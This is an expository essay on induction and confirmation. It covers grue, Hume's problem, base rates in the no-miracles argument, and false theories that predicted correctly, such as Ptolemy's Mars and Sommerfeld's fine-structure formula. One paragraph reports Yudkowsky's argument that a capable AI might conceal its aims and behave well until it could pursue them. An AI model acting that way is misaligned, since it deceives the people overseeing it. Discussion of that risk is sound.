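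Variety of evidence doesn't always help, as the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in the early 2000s. Suppose a device has a 10% chance of working, and a broken one gives a positive reading at random 10% of the time. Two positive readings from one device multiply the odds on the theory by about 12, while one positive reading from each of two such devices multiplies them by about 4.5. A broken device would rarely give two positives in a row, so the repetition is evidence that the device works. This reasoning assumes that broken devices give random readings. The OPERA fiber caused the same error every time, and variety exposes that kind of flaw.

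### Rivals that have agreed so far

Even evidence gathered without selection or shared flaws can't distinguish between two theories that predict it equally well. Suppose theory A starts with a credence of 0.10 and theory C with 0.05, and each result so far was equally probable under both. The odds between them stay at 2:1, so those results can't raise the credence in A above two thirds.

This limit can be hard to notice while the successes are coming in. If each result has a probability of 0.9 under A and C and 0.3 under every other theory, five successes raise the probability of A from 0.10 to 0.65 and that of C from 0.05 to 0.33. A scientist who had forgotten about C would think A was nearly certain.

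For many purposes this doesn't matter. If A and C also agree about the next experiment, the result they predict has a probability of about 0.89, and people can rely on it without knowing which theory is right. This becomes a problem when someone uses A in a situation where C predicts something else. The best protection is to look for such a situation and test it first, as cosmologists did when they compared the big bang with its rivals.

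In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that anyone can invent rivals like C. An object is *grue* if it is green and somebody examined it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examined it before 2050. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green" equally well. But the grue hypothesis implies that the emeralds people dig up after 2050 will be blue. No emerald has to change color for this to be true, because those are different stones from the ones people examined earlier.

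Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" as artificial just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. He defined *bleen* as blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise", and could object that our word is the one with a date in it. Goodman proposed that we generalize using words that people have often used for successful generalizations in the past. This picks out "green", but it doesn't explain why our habits of speech should be a guide to what is underground.

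The philosopher Frank Jackson thought the problem came from how we collected the evidence. If nobody had examined a green emerald before 2050, it would still be green but it would not be grue. The emeralds we have seen are grue only because we have seen them, so they give us no reason to think the others are grue. This is a good reason to reject grue, but it relies on our already believing that examining an emerald doesn't affect its color.

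Bayesians say that the two hypotheses differ in their priors. Someone might give "all emeralds are green" a credence of 0.5 and spread the other 0.5 evenly over 1,000 versions of grue, with one changeover date in each of the next 1,000 years. That person will be 99.95% sure that next year's new emeralds will be green. After a century of green emeralds, their credence that *all* emeralds are green will have risen only to 0.53, because 900 versions of grue remain. The initial 99.95% confidence comes entirely from the prior. Someone who put the whole 0.5 on a changeover next year would think that year's new emeralds equally likely to be blue or green.

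Yudkowsky's *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* gives a less artificial example, in a dialogue about an investment fund. The fund has paid every investor who withdrew after two years 144% of their original money, a gain of 20% a year. Its spokesman insists that this record is pure observation and that any doubt about the next payment is mere theory. His opponent replies that the manager may be a brilliant investor, or he may be paying old investors with new investors' money. We would expect the payments so far under either explanation, and nobody can directly observe which one is true.

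The second kind of fund has to collapse eventually. If everyone withdrew after two years and the manager earned nothing, new deposits would have to grow by 44% every two years, and after 20 years they would have to be 38 times as large as at the start. But in its early years this kind of fund pays as reliably as an honest one, so the payments hardly change the odds that a fund is honest.

Suppose one in ten funds that report such steady gains is honest, and a fraudulent one has a 50% chance of collapsing in the next two years. An investor's chance of repayment is then 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.55, however many people the fund has already repaid. The record becomes evidence that the fund is honest once a fraudulent fund could collapse. If the fund survives those two years, the odds that it is honest double from 1:9 to 2:9, which is still a probability of only 18%.

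An investor can learn much more by looking outside the record. Bernard Madoff reported steady gains for decades. In 2000 the analyst Harry Markopolos warned regulators that these gains were probably fraudulent, partly because the strategy Madoff described would have required more options trading than the market could support. Madoff's fund collapsed in 2008. Yudkowsky similarly says that to judge his own fund, we need to know how often people really earn 20% every year and how often they run frauds.

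Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue with artificial intelligence in mind. He argues that the good behavior of today's AI models is weak evidence of how more capable ones will behave, because a system clever enough to hide its aims would also behave well until it could achieve them. One reviewer thought the argument he attacks had been common in public debate, while another searched for examples and found none.

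### Leaving the tested range

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell described a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chicken should become more confident of its next meal with each feeding, so its confidence is highest just before its owner kills it. After 100 feedings, it should be about 99% confident.

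To foresee its death, the chicken needed to know why the farmer fed it, which it could not have learned from more breakfasts. He was fattening it for slaughter and would stop feeding it once it was heavy enough, but its weight rose slowly while the breakfasts stayed the same. Yudkowsky, who tells the story with a turkey and Thanksgiving, calls the mistake "a problem with being a turkey" and says that intelligent reasoning about the wider world can avoid it.

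Physicists made a similar mistake with far better evidence. For two centuries Newton's mechanics passed tests on planets, pendulums and cannonballs, all of which move slowly compared with light. Newton's formula for kinetic energy is *E* = ½*mv*², so an object with energy *E* and mass *m* should have the speed

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2E}{m}}$$

An electron's mass is equivalent to 0.511 million electronvolts of energy. If an accelerator gives an electron 0.5 million electronvolts of kinetic energy, Newton's formula puts its speed at √(2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.511), or 1.40 times the speed of light. Einstein's special theory of relativity gives 0.86 times the speed of light, so Newton's figure is 62% too high. The American physicist William Bertozzi published measurements of such electrons in 1964 and found a speed of about 0.87 times the speed of light.

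At the earth's speed around the sun, about 30 kilometers per second, the same formula is wrong by about a tenth of a millimeter per second, which nineteenth-century astronomers could not have detected. Relativity would have passed their tests as well as Newton's mechanics did, so those successes could not favor one theory over the other. The astronomers could not have compared the two, because nobody had thought of relativity yet.

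The record was still excellent evidence that Newton's equations are accurate at low speeds, and engineers rely on them today. It was much weaker evidence that the equations hold at every speed.

Scientists can protect themselves by recording the conditions under which a theory has succeeded and testing it at the extremes before relying on it there. But every test differs from past ones in countless ways, and it isn't obvious which differences matter. How far a new case lies outside the tested range is a poor guide to whether a theory will hold. Newton's law of gravitation worked for falling apples and also for Neptune, 4.5 billion kilometers away, yet a pattern can fail just outside the range where it was tested. In 1911 the Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes measured the electrical resistance of mercury as he cooled it. The resistance fell gradually down to about 4.2 kelvin, then disappeared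 within a few hundredths of a degree. Someone who had stopped at 4.3 kelvin and extended the curve by a tenth of a degree would have missed superconductivity.

### Hume's problem

Every forecast goes beyond the tested range in at least one way, because no theory has been tested in the future. In the eighteenth century the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies this step. When we infer that bread will nourish us tomorrow because it always has, he argued, we assume that nature will continue as before. Logic can't establish this assumption, because we can suppose without contradiction that bread will stop nourishing us. Experience can't establish it either, because arguing that nature will stay regular since it has been regular so far already assumes that the past is a guide to the future. Hume concluded that people make such inferences out of habit, and he didn't expect them to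 stop.

Popper accepted Hume's argument and tried to do without induction, with the difficulties described earlier. Most other philosophers have tried to defend it.

Some defend induction by arguing that it has worked well so far, so we can expect it to keep working. This is circular, as Hume saw, but its defenders say the circle is harmless because the argument only *uses* induction and doesn't include its reliability as a premise. However, the opposite method can be defended in the same way. Someone who always expects the future to be unlike the past has a terrible record, and can use that method to conclude that the record is about to improve.

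The British philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1952 that Hume's question makes no sense. He compared asking whether it is reasonable to rely on induction to asking whether the law is legal, because he thought basing our beliefs on past experience is part of what "reasonable" means. He may be right about the word, but someone deciding whether to eat the bread can't use a definition to find out if it will be nourishing.

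Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, tried to show that induction is our best bet even if we can't prove that it works. Suppose we want to know how often a kind of event happens in the long run. If the frequency settles down to some value, we will eventually come close to that value by using the frequency observed so far as our estimate. If it never settles down, there is no value for any method to find. So we lose nothing by using induction. But countless other methods have the same guarantee. For example, we could take the observed frequency after *n* cases and add 10/*n*. The addition shrinks toward zero, but after 20 cases it still raises the estimate by 0.5. Reichenbach's argument gives us no reason to prefer the unadjusted estimate within any period that matters to us.

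The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has developed a stronger version of Reichenbach's argument, using theorems from the mathematics of machine learning. He recommends tracking how well different methods of prediction have done and giving more weight to the successful ones. Suppose a person combines the forecasts of ten methods this way for 1,000 rounds, with each round's error on a scale from 0 to 1. For a broad class of error measures, the person's average error will exceed that of the best method by at most about 0.034. The proof doesn't assume that nature is regular, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. Schurz says that since induction has been the best method so far, we have good reason to use it now. His result answers Hume's challenge better than Reichenbach's did, but it only compares methods with one another. If all ten are about to fail, it guarantees only that we will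 do almost as well as the best of them.

Bayes' rule doesn't solve the problem either, because what we learn from experience depends on the prior. Suppose someone gives the same prior probability to every possible sequence of successes and failures in 101 trials. After 100 successes, only two sequences remain, one ending in success and the other in failure, and they are equally probable. This person obeys Bayes' rule but still gives success on the next trial a probability of 1/2, while a follower of Laplace gives it 101/102. Howson concluded that probability theory, like logic, shows which conclusions follow from our starting assumptions but can't supply those assumptions.

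John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks it was a mistake to look for one general justification of induction. If a few samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, we can safely conclude that all bismuth does, but we can't conclude that all wax melts at 91°C because a few samples do. The arguments have the same form, but we know that samples of a pure element are alike in such respects and that "wax" covers many different mixtures. Norton thinks facts like these justify each inference, without a universal principle. Critics reply that we learned those facts by induction too, so Hume's doubt applies to them as well. Even so, Norton's view explains, as the general defenses don't, why we should trust the mass of the electron more than a fund that has always paid 144%. Hume's doubt can't explain the difference, because it applies equally to both. We trust the electron more because we know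 of nothing inside it that could change its mass, and we know that people who promise 20% a year often can't keep paying it.

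## Does a record of success make a theory probably true?

People can rely on a theory's predictions, as engineers rely on Newton's, without believing that the theory is true. *Scientific realism* is the view that well-confirmed theories of mature sciences are at least approximately true. On this view, for example, electrons really exist and behave much as physicists describe. *Anti-realists* may accept the predictions but doubt that their success shows the theories are even approximately true.

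*The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) describes the *no-miracles argument* as the most popular argument for realism of the past forty years. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known version in 1975, when he called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Magnus and Callender, 2004) gives quantum electrodynamics as an example of such success. This theory of how light interacts with charged particles predicts the strength of an electron's magnetism to better than one part in a billion. A realist would say that such agreement would be an incredible coincidence if the theory were badly wrong about electrons.

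The argument has two premises. Let T be the claim that a theory is approximately true, and S the claim that it is successful:

1. True theories usually succeed, so P(S | T) is high.
2. False theories rarely succeed, so P(S | not-T) is low.

Realists conclude that a successful theory is probably true, that is, that P(T | S) is high. To make the second premise more plausible, many count successful predictions, but not accommodations, as success.

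### The medical test

In 2000 Howson objected that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, and he illustrated this with a medical test. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people has a disease. A test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. A person chosen at random tests positive. Dyck writes in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy* (2023) that people asked about tests like this most often put the chance of disease at 95%. Magnus and Callender cite evidence that physicians make the same mistake.

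The right answer is about 2%. Out of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease, and all of them test positive. Of the 99,900 healthy people, 5%, or 4,995, also test positive. So only 100 of the 5,095 people who test positive have the disease. Those who answer 95% have ignored the *base rate*, the share of the population that has the disease.

The same numbers could describe scientific theories:

| Medical test | Scientific theories |
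|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 people has the disease | 1 in 1,000 theories is approximately true |
| Everyone with the disease tests positive | Every true theory succeeds |
| 5% of healthy people test positive | 5% of false theories succeed |
| A positive result means a 2% chance of disease | A successful theory has a 2% chance of being true |

Both premises hold in this example, yet a successful theory is almost certainly false. Success is still good evidence, because it multiplies the odds that the theory is true by 20. But the odds started at 1:999, so they rise only to 20:999. A successful theory would be more likely true than false only if the base rate were above about 1 in 21.

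A skeptic can give reasons for a very low base rate. Many theories can fit the same data, and if they contradict each other, at most one is true. Howson pointed out that we can invent endless rivals of the "grue" kind. Even without those, there may be many *unconceived alternatives*, rival theories that nobody has thought of but that fit the evidence as well. Realists can't simply insist on a higher base rate, because the dispute is about how often theories are true. Howson (2013), in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, saw no realistic hope of reviving the argument.

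Howson's objection doesn't show that successful theories are probably false. As Dyck notes, nobody has established that the base rate is low, either. In the medical example we know that 1 person in 1,000 is ill, but we have no comparable figure for theories.

### Doing without a base rate

Some realists have tried to show that we can ignore the base rate. The philosopher Stathis Psillos drew on an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants hear that 15% of the cabs in a city are blue and the rest are green, and that a witness who is right 80% of the time says the cab in a hit-and-run accident was blue. The chance that the cab was blue is only 41%, but most people say 80%. They do take the base rate into account if they hear instead that green cabs cause 85% of the accidents involving cabs, because that seems relevant to what caused this one.

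Psillos concluded that a base rate matters only if it helps explain what happened. He argued that a theory's falsity doesn't explain its success, so we can ignore how many theories are false. Dyck replies that being healthy doesn't explain a positive test result either, yet no reputable epidemiologist would ignore how rare the disease is. In one of Psillos's examples, a successful theory has only about a 17% chance of being true, but he still thinks we may accept it.

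*The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* offers a different defense, that people neglect a base rate only if they have access to it, and nobody knows how common true theories are. That may clear realists of carelessness, but without the base rate they still can't conclude that a successful theory is probably true, just as a doctor who doesn't know how common a disease is can't tell a patient who tests positive that she probably has it.

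Realists can also drop probabilities and argue by *inference to the best explanation* that we should believe successful theories are approximately true because nothing else explains their success as well. Dyck objects that philosophers don't agree on what makes one explanation better than another, and that they often defend their standards by pointing out that scientists use them, which assumes that science leads to true explanations. Dyck adds that anti-realists doubt that the best explanation is usually true, so this argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who isn't already a realist.

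Golemon (2026), in *An Inductive No-Miracles Argument*, returns to a probabilistic argument and tries to avoid any premise about explanation. He revised the argument in response to the philosopher Kok Yong Lee, who had objected that an earlier version was either invalid or led to a collapse in the probabilities. By Bayes' rule, a successful theory is probably true only if the base rate of true theories isn't extremely low, so a realist using any form of this argument needs some reason to rule out such a low rate.

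### Working back from the success rate

Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, argues that the medical example is misleading because it assumes random sampling. Doctors usually test people with symptoms, who are more likely than the general population to have the disease. Scientists likewise choose which theories to test, and Henderson takes the high success rate of science as evidence that their choices favor true theories.

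Dyck objects that this replaces one unknown base rate with another. Suppose only one in a million possible theories is true, and scientists are 100 times as likely to test a true theory as a false one. The base rate among tested theories is then about 1 in 10,000. If success multiplies the odds by 20, a successful theory still has only about a 1 in 500 chance of being true. So even if scientists choose well, we need to know how rare true theories are among the possible ones before we can conclude that a successful theory is probably true.

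In 2018 the philosophers Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann found a way to set a minimum for the base rate without knowing that. They start from the share of a field's tested theories that have succeeded. If a new theory in the field is like the others, that share is also its probability of success, P(S), before anyone tests it. Like the overall probability of any evidence, it has two parts:

$$P(S) = P(S \mid T)\,P(T) + P(S \mid \text{not-}T)\,P(\text{not-}T)$$

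The first part can't be larger than P(T), because P(S | T) is at most 1. Let *k* be an upper limit on how often false theories succeed. The second part can't be larger than *k*, because P(not-T) is also at most 1. So P(S) is at most P(T) + *k*, which means that

$$P(T) \geq P(S) - k$$

Suppose 40% of the theories in a field succeed, and false theories succeed at most 5% of the time. The prior probability that a new theory is true is then at least 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. If the theory goes on to succeed, the probability that it is false is

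$$P(\text{not-}T \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid \text{not-}T)\,P(\text{not-}T)}{P(S)} \leq \frac{0.05 \times 0.65}{0.40} \approx 0.08$$

so it is true with a probability of at least 0.92.

Counting theories gives the same result. Out of 100 theories, 40 succeed. At least 35 of the 100 are true, so at most 65 are false, and at most 5% of those, or about three, succeed. So at least 37 or so of the 40 successful theories are true.

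The medical test works the same way. If 1 in 1,000 of a clinic's patients had the disease, about 5% of all its patients would test positive. If 40% test positive, the disease must be much more common there. A skeptic who accepts that false theories rarely succeed must likewise explain why so many theories in the field succeed.

The argument can work even in a field with a low success rate. A successful theory is more likely true than false as long as the success rate is more than twice *k*. If *k* is 0.05, a success rate above 10% is enough.

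Dawid and Hartmann think Howson refuted only a weaker version of the argument, which starts with a single theory chosen because it succeeded. They compare this to picking out the winner of a lottery after the draw. If a fair lottery has a million numbers, all of them sold, somebody is bound to win, so a win is no evidence of fraud. But suppose people have bought only ten numbers and one of them wins. Someone who had put the chance of fraud at 1% should now put it at about 99.9%. As with the stock swindle, we need to know how many tries were made. Putnam wrote about the success of science rather than of one theory, so Dawid and Hartmann think he had the stronger version in mind.

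### Which theories should we count?

To calculate a success rate, you have to count the failures as well as the successes. Magnus and Callender argue that this can't be done, because nobody can count or even fairly sample all the theories that scientists have considered. For example, they ask how many theories Newtonian mechanics counts as, since physicists kept changing it and held different versions. Dyck adds that the historical record has gaps, which are unlikely to be random.

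Counting only the theories that scientists now accept doesn't show whether success makes a theory probably true. Scientists accept theories largely because they succeed, so nearly all the theories counted will be successful whether or not they are true.

Nyström (2025) replies in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?* that realists don't need an exact count. In the example with *k* at 0.05, knowing that the success rate is above 10% would be enough. That makes the task easier, though people would still have to agree on what counts as a theory and as a success.

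Dyck raises a more serious problem, which is that the success rate and *k* have to describe the same group of theories. Most people would agree that a false theory picked at random from everything anyone might propose would almost certainly fail. But scientists discard the obviously bad theories before testing them, and the remaining false theories are probably much better at making correct predictions.

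Suppose scientists propose 1,000 theories and test the most promising 100. Forty succeed, but 20 of those are false. Suppose also that the other 960 theories are all false and that the 900 untested ones would have failed.

| | All 1,000 proposed theories | The 100 tested theories |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 4% | 40% |
| False theories | 980 | 80 |
| False theories that succeed | 20 | 20 |
| Success rate of false theories | 2% | 25% |

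Either column, used by itself, correctly gives a successful theory a 50% chance of being true. But a realist who takes the share of theories that are true (40%) from the tested theories and the success rate of false theories (2%) from all proposed theories will calculate a 97% chance. This mistake is easy to make because the history of science mostly records theories that somebody took seriously, while our sense that false theories rarely succeed may come from imagining all the bad ones.

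### Why should past success carry over to a new theory?

Boge (2018), in *An argument against global no miracles arguments*, questions whether the success of earlier theories is evidence for a new one just because they share a subject. He imagines weather forecasters in ancient Greece who have had some success using experience and their own ideas about the weather. If a new forecaster arrives and we know nothing about her methods, Boge thinks we could reasonably doubt that she will do as well as the others.

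The doubt is stronger for new scientific theories. To make a novel prediction, a theory usually has to disagree with earlier ones somewhere, and their successes don't show that the new theory is right where it disagrees. Boge points out that general relativity could easily have failed where it differed from Newton's theory. Physicists also considered many alternatives to general relativity before anyone had confirmed it. Boge asks why they shouldn't have expected those alternatives to succeed too, if past success in physics was a good guide.

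Nyström answers that if we know nothing about a theory except its field, we have no reason to expect it to do better or worse than the field's average. We should raise our estimate of that average after each success and lower it after each failure. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a simple version of this method, if 40 out of 100 theories have succeeded, the next one's probability of success is 41/102, or about 40%. Someone who expects a new theory to do worse has to say what makes it different. A difference could also favor the new theory, for example if scientists have become better at developing theories.

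Nyström sees nothing wrong with expecting an alternative to general relativity to succeed and then finding that it fails. A run of failures would lower the estimated success rate, but the original estimate could still have been reasonable.

Nyström is right that a reasonable forecast can turn out wrong, but forecasts for competing theories need more care. If five theories predict different values for the same measurement, at most one can succeed, so their chances can average no more than 20% and can't all be 40%. Nyström says this kind of specific information should replace the field's average. Since new theories usually have known competitors, that average may often be a poor guide to any one theory's chances.

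### How rarely do false theories succeed?

Boge's second objection concerns fields whose successful theories contradict one another. Some models of the atomic nucleus assume that the particles inside it interact strongly, while others assume they hardly interact. Physicists need both assumptions to derive the full range of successful predictions.

Suppose the 100 theories in a field fall into ten groups of equal size, and theories from different groups can't both be true. At most ten of the theories are true, so if 40 succeed, at least 30 of those are false. At least a third of the false theories therefore succeed. But if *k* were 0.05, Dawid and Hartmann's formula would require at least 35 true theories, which is more than the ten possible here.

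Boge takes this as a reason to doubt the use of past success rates. Nyström replies that the success rate may be a good guide to how often future theories will succeed, and instead rejects the premise that false theories rarely succeed. This preserves the logic of Dawid and Hartmann's argument, but a realist can no longer use the argument in a field like this.

The whole argument depends mainly on that second premise. The table keeps the success rate at 40%, assumes that every true theory succeeds, and changes only how often false theories do:

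| Success rate of false theories | Share of all theories that are true | Chance that a successful theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 37% | 92% |
| 10% | 33% | 83% |
| 25% | 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% |

The premise matters so much because the calculation uses it twice, first to work out how common true theories are and then how strongly success supports a particular theory. Dawid and Hartmann don't claim to have established the premise. They show that anyone who accepts both premises and finds a high enough success rate can't avoid the conclusion by assuming a tiny base rate. An anti-realist can accept their proof but reject the second premise, for instance by citing successful past theories that scientists now regard as false.

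### Does it matter how stable a field has been?

Sprenger (2015), in *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, shows that the length of time a successful theory has lasted can also be evidence that it is *empirically adequate*, which is a more modest claim than that it is true. An empirically adequate theory is right about everything we can observe, even if it is wrong about what we cannot observe.

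A theory with many good rivals, including ones nobody has thought of yet, is less likely to be empirically adequate. It is also less likely to last, because scientists will probably discover one of the rivals and change their minds. If the theory has gone several decades without major change, there may not be many good rivals to find.

An example from Sprenger's model shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a theory has only a 1% chance of having no good rivals, and an inadequate theory has a 25% chance of succeeding. Sprenger assumes that the theory is no more likely to be adequate than any of its rivals, and that a theory with *j* rivals has a 1 in *j* + 1 chance of lasting.

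| Evidence | Probability that the theory is empirically adequate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| It has succeeded | 16% |
| It has succeeded and lasted for decades | 68% |

Most of the support here comes from the theory's stability, which counts in its favor even though false theories succeed fairly often. How much it counts depends on how readily scientists would find a good rival and switch to it. If they are reluctant to give up a familiar theory, as Sprenger acknowledges they may be, that theory could last for decades despite having many good rivals.

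Sprenger takes the idea of using stability from the philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach, who observed that scientific output has doubled about every 20 years and that at least 80% of all scientific work has been done since 1950. Fahrbach argued that major theories such as evolution and the periodic table have remained stable over that period. Sprenger takes no position on whether this history is right, but he notes that a theory can look stable while its central concepts change, as biologists' ideas of fitness and natural selection may have.

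Boge objects that empirical adequacy is not enough for a realist, especially in quantum physics. We may be able to observe only the behavior of measuring devices there, so a theory could be right about all of that behavior and still be wrong about the particles.

Sprenger concludes that the no-miracles argument can be strong in some fields and weak in others. Magnus and Callender similarly recommend what they call *retail* arguments, about particular things such as atoms or neutrinos, over *wholesale* arguments about all of mature science. In a retail argument, scientists can often find the base rate they need. When physicists were looking for the W particle, which carries one of the fundamental forces, they had to know how often other events would look like a W particle. They could calculate this from separate theories they had already tested.

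Doctors can find out which positive test results were wrong because people with a disease eventually develop symptoms. Nobody has a similar way to check how often theories in general are true. Magnus and Callender point out that nothing comparable happens later to reveal that a theory is true. A false theory that has succeeded so far may also keep succeeding for a long time.

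## How have false theories made correct predictions?

Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory of gravity to infer one unseen planet from the motion of Uranus and another from the motion of Mercury. Johann Galle found the first, Neptune, close to where Le Verrier had told him to look. The second, Vulcan, does not exist. In his work on Mercury, published in 1859, Le Verrier concluded that unseen matter near the sun was pulling on the planet. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, then wrote to him about seeing a small black disc cross the face of the sun. Le Verrier questioned him in person, believed him, and calculated an orbit for the supposed planet.

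The discovery of Neptune was good evidence that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus and that Newton's theory works in the outer solar system. It was weaker evidence for the details of Le Verrier's calculation. He put the planet's average distance from the sun at 36 times the earth's and its mass at about 36 earths, but the correct figures are 30 and 17. He still got the direction right because a heavier planet farther away pulls on Uranus much as a lighter, nearer one does, and because the orbit he calculated ran close to the real one in the decades when Uranus was passing Neptune. One success also did little to show that a hidden planet causes every unexplained irregularity in an orbit, as Le Verrier assumed one did in Mercury's case.

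If Einstein's theory is right, Newton's is false, yet Newton's correctly predicted where Neptune would be found. Under general relativity, Mercury's orbit turns an extra 43 arcseconds per century, but Uranus's turns only about 0.002 extra. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed more than 60 arcseconds from its expected position. The error in Newton's theory was far too small to matter by comparison, so an astronomer using relativity would have told Galle to look in the same place.

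### Laudan's list

In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan published a list of once-successful theories that scientists later rejected. They relied on things that do not exist, including the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humors of medicine, phlogiston, the ether, and caloric, a weightless fluid that chemists once identified with heat. Laudan thought he could make the list much longer, and philosophers have drawn from it an argument called the *pessimistic induction*: many successful past theories turned out to be false, and today's successful theories are not different in kind, so they are probably false too. Pizzochero (2025), in *Two Wrongs Make One Right*, notes that Laudan also found the opposite pattern. Eighteenth-century chemists were right that atoms exist, but their atomic theory had little success.

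The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* traces this worry to a controversy over the "bankruptcy of science" in Paris in the 1890s, when intellectuals such as Ferdinand Brunetière and Leo Tolstoy argued that scientific theories never last.

Laudan's argument is weak as an induction. He chose his examples because the theories had failed, and nobody has counted the successful theories that survived, so we can't infer from his list what share of successful theories are false. But realists need false theories to succeed only rarely, and each good example makes that harder to believe.

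Psillos replied that many of the theories Laudan cited came from immature sciences, which realists had never defended. Peter Vickers writes in *Sommerfeld's Miracle* that realists now widely think nearly all of Laudan's cases are less damaging than they first appeared, because the success was modest or supported only the parts of the theory that survived. The cases that trouble realists most are those where a false theory gave a precise and correct result that nobody had built into it.

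### Ptolemy's Mars

*Did Ptolemy make novel predictions?* (Carman and Díez, 2015) brought earth-centered astronomy into this debate. In the second century Ptolemy put the earth at rest and had Mars move on a small circle, called an epicycle, whose center moved around a larger circle. For more than a thousand years, his tables gave usable positions for Mars.

Ptolemy's false assumption that the earth stands still did little harm to his predictions. The line of sight from the earth to Mars is the sum of two arrows, one from the earth to the sun and one from the sun to Mars. Arrows give the same sum in either order, so Ptolemy could use a large circle in place of Mars's orbit around the sun, and an epicycle, a smaller circle carried on the large one, in place of the earth's orbit. He made the epicycle's radius 0.658 times that of the large circle (39.5 to 60), close to the actual ratio of the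 earth's orbit to Mars's, 0.656. He fitted his ratio to observations, but the positions he forecast for later years were predictions.

Ptolemy also made the epicycle's center move at a steady rate as seen from a point off the center of the large circle. The resulting motion closely matches how a planet speeds up as it nears the sun, which Johannes Kepler described in 1609.

A wrong theory of this kind is reliable only for predicting the direction in which a planet appears. Ptolemy's astronomy kept Venus always nearer to us than the sun, so we should never see it almost fully lit. But when Galileo began observing Venus through a telescope in 1610, he saw it go through a full set of phases like the moon's.

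### Laplace and the speed of sound

Newton had calculated the speed of sound in air from its pressure *P* and density *ρ*, as √(*P*/*ρ*). At 15°C that gives 288 meters per second, about 15% below the true speed of 340. In the early nineteenth century Laplace found the mistake. A sound wave squeezes the air so quickly that the heat has no time to escape, and the warmed air pushes back harder. The corrected formula is

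$$v = \sqrt{\frac{\gamma P}{\rho}}$$

where *γ* compares the heat needed to warm air by one degree at constant pressure with the heat needed at constant volume. For air *γ* is about 1.40, which raises Newton's figure to 340.

Physicists already knew the speed of sound, but experimenters measured *γ* separately, so Laplace could calculate the speed without relying on the known value. The early measurements of *γ* were rough, and his results became more accurate as those measurements improved.

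Laplace explained the warming with caloric. He thought air contained some of this fluid in a form a thermometer couldn't detect, and that compressing the air released it as detectable heat. No such fluid exists. Air warms when compressed because the compression does work on it. Laplace's formula still holds because it requires only that heat doesn't flow from one part of the air to another as the wave passes and that *γ* has its measured value, both of which are true whatever heat is made of.

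### Sommerfeld's formula

Hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies, and in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found that some of its spectral lines are really two or more lines very close together. The physicist Niels Bohr explained the main lines in 1913 by letting the electron circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, but his model couldn't explain this *fine structure*. In 1916 the German physicist Arnold Sommerfeld allowed elliptical orbits as well and applied special relativity to the moving electron. To a close approximation, its energy then comes out as

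$$E(n,k) = -\frac{13.6\ \text{eV}}{n^2}\left[1 + \frac{\alpha^2}{n^2}\left(\frac{n}{k} - \frac{3}{4}\right)\right]$$

The whole number *n* sets the size of the orbit, *k* runs from 1 to *n* and sets its shape, and *α* is a constant of about 1/137. For *n* = 2, the two possible shapes differ in energy by 0.000045 electronvolts. Light in hydrogen's red line carries about 1.89 electronvolts, so the formula predicts that the line is split by roughly one part in 42,000. Friedrich Paschen persuaded most physicists that Sommerfeld was right by measuring the splitting in ionized helium, where it is 16 times as wide.

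In 1928 Paul Dirac derived Sommerfeld's formula for the energies from a new relativistic quantum mechanics, in which electrons don't follow orbits. Physicists now attribute the fine structure to the electron's *spin*, a built-in angular momentum that Sommerfeld didn't know about when he derived the formula. Werner Heisenberg wondered whether Sommerfeld's success was a miracle, and Ralph Kronig called it "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics".

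The popular explanation is that Sommerfeld made two mistakes that canceled, by ignoring both the electron's wave nature and its spin. Treating the electron as a wave lowers *k* by a half, and spin then moves it up or down by a half, back to a whole number. Erwin Schrödinger's relativistic equation left out only spin, and its total splitting for *n* = 2 is 8/3 times the correct value, according to *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective* (2025).

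| Calculation | Values in place of *k* when *n* = 2 | Splitting, with Sommerfeld's as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sommerfeld: orbits, no spin | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Schrödinger: waves, no spin | ½ and 1½ | 2.67 |
| Dirac: waves and spin | 1 and 2 | 1 |

*Semiclassical quantisation rules for the Dirac and Pauli equations* puts the cancellation down to "a freak of nature". Vickers (2018) disagrees in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*. Spin appeared in Dirac's theory when he made quantum mechanics consistent with relativity, so it is not a separate assumption that can be removed. Relativity made the elliptical orbits in Sommerfeld's theory rotate slowly, and Vickers argues that this rotation plays the same role as spin does in Dirac's theory. He relies on the physicist Lawrence Biedenharn, who compared the two derivations in 1983 and found that they correspond closely at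 every stage.

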